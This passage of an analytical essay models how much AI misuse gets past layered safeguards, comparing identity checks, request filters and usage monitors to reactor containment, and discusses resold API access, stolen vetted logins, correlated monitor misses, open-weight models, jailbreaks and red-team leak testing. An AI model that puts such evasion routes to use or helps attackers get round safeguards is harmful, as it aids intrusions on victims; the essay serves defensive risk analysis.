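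Along one route, the shares that the layers pass multiply. Across routes, the results add up, weighted by how many attempts take each route:

leakage of a route = share passed by layer 1 × share passed by layer 2 × …

total leakage = sum over all routes of (share of attempts × leakage of the route)

In this invented example, most attackers open an account with the developer, some buy access from a reseller, and a few download an open-weight model.

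| Route | Share of attempts | Verification passes | Filter passes | Monitoring passes | Leakage of the route | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | 70% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Resold access | 20% | 100% | 5% | 80% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Open-weight model | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| All routes | 100% | | | | | 10.87% |

Resold access always passes verification because the provider checks the account holder, not the buyer. It usually escapes monitoring too, because a relay mixes many people's requests. The 100% for the open-weight route means that the attacker always gets the model's help, not that every attack succeeds.

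About 92% of the total leakage comes from the open-weight route, which only a tenth of the attackers use. If the developer cuts the filter's failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, the total falls only from 10.87% to 10.44%, a relative reduction of 4%. Reactors show a similar pattern, since most of the estimated risk to the population presumably comes from accidents that break or bypass the containment rather than from leakage at the permitted rate.

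AI and reactor leakage percentages can be compared only as numbers, because the AI figures are shares of attempts and the reactor figures are shares of radioactive material. The reactor in the earlier worked example would release about 0.3% of its iodine-131 over a whole accident if the containment held. By the same arithmetic, the three damaged cores at Fukushima released roughly 2 to 9% of theirs. The direct route's 0.1% is below the figure for an intact containment, and the total of 10.87% is above the Fukushima range.

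### When layers fail together

Multiplying the layers' shares is valid only if the layers fail independently, so that an attempt that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this condition and observes that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Independence can make it very unlikely that every layer fails. In an example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a set of independent safety measures would all fail together only once in ten billion cases.

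Ee and colleagues describe an accident in which the safety measures were not independent. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a detonation. If each mechanism had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of failing (an invented figure), all four would fail together once in 100 million cases. But because the accident itself removed three of them, the chance of all four failing once the aircraft had broken up would have been one in a hundred.

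*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on accidents at particle physics laboratories, gives a corrected formula for two barriers:

chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Here q₁ and q₂ are the barriers' separate chances of failure, and c is the chance of a common cause that defeats both. The same correction works for three layers. Suppose 2% of the attempts on the direct route use a login stolen from a vetted security company. The login passes verification, the filter is more permissive for that account, and the monitor treats hacking requests from it as normal. The route's leakage rises 21-fold, from 0.1% to 2.1% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001), even though each layer still stops ordinary attempts as well as before.

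Layers can also share a weakness without failing completely. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact share of attempts that two layers both miss:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each layer misses on its own, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is zero if they are independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often layers miss the same dangerous actions in systems that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Two AI checkers that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions would together have missed 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed rules paired with one AI checker missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected of independent layers.

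Request filters and usage monitors are both AI classifiers. If their misses had the same correlation of 0.43, the monitor in the example would catch only about 5% of the attempts that the filter missed, instead of 80%, and the direct route would leak 0.47%. The true correlation may be lower because a monitor can compare weeks of traffic, while a filter usually sees one conversation. It could also be higher, since nobody in Yang's test was trying to fool the checkers. A layer with correlated misses still helps whenever it stops something the other misses, but a developer may gain more from a check that does not depend on the wording of a request, such as a spending limit.

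### A weaker open model, and users who switch

The example assumes that an open-weight model helps an attacker as much as the hosted one. If attackers succeed half as often with it, the open-weight route contributes 5% instead of 10%, and the total falls to 5.87%. That route still accounts for 85% of the total, and halving the filter's failures would then cut the total by 7%.

How much weaker an open model is depends on the task. In June, Uren cited an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from January, was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, so "half as useful" may now underestimate open models' usefulness for hacking.

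The example also assumes that blocked attackers give up. The restrictions stop about 89 of every 100 attempts, and some of those attackers will download an open-weight model instead. The table shows the total leakage if they do.

| Share of blocked attackers who switch | Open model equally useful | Open model half as useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 19.8% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 55.4% | 28.2% |
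| All | 100% | 50.4% |

Switching also weakens the case for better filters. If half of the blocked attackers switch to an equally useful model, halving the filter's failures reduces the total by only 0.4%, because half of the additional people it stops get help elsewhere. If everyone switches, the restrictions protect people only to the extent that the open model is worse than the hosted one. In the bottom right cell, that gap still prevents about half of the harm.

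Some attackers will try a reseller first. If everyone stopped on the direct route then tried a reseller, 4% of them would get through, and the leakage among people who start on the direct route would be 4.1% instead of 0.1%. An attacker's chance of getting help therefore depends mostly on the leakiest route they know about and can afford.

### Casual and determined attackers

A single switching rate hides how much attackers differ in persistence. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware out of anger or curiosity may stop at the first refusal. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, study a more persistent group, novices with less than $30,000 who spend over two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Criminal gangs and intelligence services have more money and skill than these novices.

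A provider cannot always tell these groups apart. Anthropic found that the highest-risk users in its data on cyber misuse differed from the rest in the techniques they asked for, not in whether they used an API or a coding tool. It expects requests to become a weaker sign of risk as more people ask for advanced techniques. The best sign may then be the software that attackers build around a model to let it carry out many steps by itself.

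Suppose 900 of 1,000 attempts are casual and 100 are determined (these figures are also invented). The casual attackers use direct accounts and give up when blocked, so about one of them gets through. The determined ones all end up using an equally useful open-weight model. The restrictions have stopped about 90% of the attempts.

Now suppose that a determined attempt does 50 times as much harm as a casual one. Without restrictions, the total harm would be 5,900 units (900 + 100 × 50). With restrictions, it would be about 5,001, a reduction of only 15%. If the open-weight model is half as useful, the reduction is 58%. Most of the blocked requests that a developer reports may therefore be the ones that would have done the least harm.

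Severity can also vary too widely for an average to be useful. One successful attempt to start a pandemic could do more harm than every scam a provider ever stops, so it makes sense to estimate leakage separately for each kind of harm. The siting rules avoid this problem by limiting the dose a person can receive instead of counting leaks.

### The rise in attacks reported in November

On 24 November 2026, three officials of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Their post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI agent through a break-in. Developers originally meant these programs for authorised security tests. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agent searches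 all of a target's internet-facing systems for flaws and tries to exploit them in quick succession. The attackers combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

Those two routes leak the most in the example. CyberScoop also quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who said at a hacker conference the week before that many groups use older open models, such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and ask again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent a target and hardly any instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that gave access to a database.

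The NCSC also reported that none of the weaknesses were new. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency believes the frameworks' tools give a typical attacker no new capability and mainly make attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. The tools also generate a lot of noticeable activity on a victim's network, so defenders can detect them easily, though future frameworks may be stealthier.

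Three weeks earlier, the agency had seemed less certain that attacks were rising. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two reports are compatible because the attacks the NCSC described in late November used old weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones.

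This evidence fits the example but does not confirm it. Attackers may choose open models and resellers because they are cheap, and might do so even if direct accounts had no restrictions. The absence of new techniques may mean that restrictions on models such as Mythos kept the most dangerous abilities from attackers, or that attackers did not need those abilities while so many old flaws remained open.

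Investigators can't tell how well the restrictions work from the number of attacks alone. Suppose they count 1,000 AI-assisted attacks, one for every attempt that got a model's help. If total leakage is 10.9%, there were about 9,200 attempts and the restrictions stopped about 8,200, but if leakage is 50%, there were 2,000 attempts and the restrictions stopped 1,000. A rise in attacks could likewise come from more attempts, more leakage or better detection by victims.

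Researchers cannot answer the question from providers' own records either. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. Researchers would have to find out what people did after a provider blocked them, perhaps from seized devices, criminal forums or interviews with offenders.

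The NCSC's most useful finding for reducing harm is that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. In the formula, a potential victim's defences are another layer, which covers every route. If better patching and access controls stopped half of the attacks that now succeed, harm from all three routes would halve, while halving the filter's failures would reduce leakage by only 4%. But many security weaknesses remained because organisations had not followed existing advice, and a small hospital may not have the staff to follow it even after another warning.

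### The five properties, applied to AI

The siting calculation works because a reactor accident has five properties. AI partly shares some of them, but only while the developer controls the model.

A reactor core's power limits how much iodine it can hold. A developer can limit how many answers a hosted model gives, but not how much harm one answer does. A single exploit for widely used software may work against thousands of organisations. A model can also become more useful to attackers after its release. CyberScoop describes how a harness, software that guides a model and manages its memory, can turn an easily available open model into a powerful hacking tool.

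Distance and time reduce the danger from a radioactive release more reliably than the danger from AI misuse. An attacker in another country can reach a hospital's network as easily as one next door. The closest equivalent to distance is the effort an attack takes. Each extra hour of work makes some attackers give up, much as each extra kilometre from a reactor lowers the dose. But a published jailbreak can remove those hours for everyone at once, whereas a town's distance from a reactor stays the same in an accident. Time helps only partly. Exploits lose their value as owners install patches, but a downloaded model keeps its abilities.

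Like a reactor, a hosted model has one location as long as nobody steals the weights, but an open-weight model has no single location. Even with a hosted model, the people at risk are everywhere, so an operator cannot remove them from an exclusion area.

Developers can test filters, identity checks and network limits, and many do. Unlike the leak rate of a reactor containment, however, the result of a filter test depends on the tester's skill, and it can become out of date the day someone publishes a new technique for bypassing filters.

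Estimates of reactor leakage don't have to account for an opponent. Estimates for AI restrictions do, which undermines the other properties that make the reactor calculation work. DiNunno and colleagues dealt with uncertain weather by assuming that the wind always blows straight at the person whose dose is being calculated. This pessimistic assumption still gave a finite dose and a usable distance. The equivalent for AI is to assume that every determined attacker takes the leakiest route. In the example, that route leaks 100%, which is a valid upper limit but doesn't help decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

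### What developers' safety frameworks prove

A reactor operator has to show that its containment leaks less than the licence allows. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' safety policies, looked for comparable evidence in the policies of 12 companies. They took their 65 criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

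In this assessment, "containment" means security against the theft of a model, and "deployment measures" are safeguards against misuse. No company proved that its measures of either kind met its own thresholds. Amazon scored highest on this criterion for containment, with 50%, because it verifies some of its security mathematically. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. No company scored above 25% for deployment measures.

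None of the frameworks sets a measurable limit for misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A reactor's licence, by contrast, sets a maximum leak rate, so an inspector can establish that a plant has failed to meet it. Only OpenAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, described any external verification of their deployment measures, and both left it optional.

The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic also contained clauses on marginal risk. Under Anthropic's, the company might lower its requirements if another developer released similar abilities without equivalent safeguards. In the example, a leaky route elsewhere would be a reason to allow more leakage on the direct route. This is reasonable if blocked attackers all switch routes anyway, but it would increase the harm from casual attackers, who don't switch when blocked.

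Stelling and colleagues judged published documents, so a company with good but unpublished practices would score poorly, and one that broke its promises could score well. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment. The scores do not cover some of the companies that matter most for the open-weight route. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had promised frameworks but not published them, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither promised nor published one.

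### A leak test for AI restrictions

Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, describe what a developer could measure instead. Their procedure produces a number of hours:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the likely ways of causing a particular kind of harm.
2. Testers who are more skilled than the expected attackers, and who earn money for each success, try to get the requests answered. The developer records how long this takes.
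3. The developer does not ban these testers but adds the time a ban would have cost them. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team cannot use.
4. Testing continues after release, and the testers may search social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, as real attackers would.

If a project needs 50 harmful answers and each takes four hours of evading restrictions (invented figures), the attacker must spend an extra 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. The developer estimates how many attackers would spend that time. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the average damage per success. The developer subtracts the harm expected if it had not released the model.

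Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because each attempt takes time, so a developer that could respond within one month would be fast enough. They call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they leave open how to deal with attacks that need only a few requests or very little time. An intrusion like the three-hour takeover of a company's cloud systems would be over long before the developer responded.

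Their calculation measures the harm that one hosted model adds. An open-weight model already available to attackers would presumably count as part of the existing risk, so the hosted model could pass while total leakage remained high. A test of total leakage would also have to cover other routes, such as open-weight models.

It would also have to test the layers together, since Yang's results show that scores for separate layers can be misleading. An independent body could send harmless test projects through a complete route, including access bought from a reseller, without telling the provider's monitoring staff. If 40 of 1,000 projects on the resale route succeeded, the estimated leakage would be 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 5.4%. If all 1,000 projects on the direct route failed, that would show only that leakage was probably below 0.3%. Showing that it was probably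 below 0.1% would take about 3,000 projects without a success.

Such a test would be awkward to run. The testers would be paying resellers who may use stolen accounts, so they would need the police and probably the account owners to cooperate. The open-weight route has no barrier to test, so the testers would instead measure how often the same projects succeed with the best downloadable model. They would have to repeat the measurement whenever a stronger model came out.
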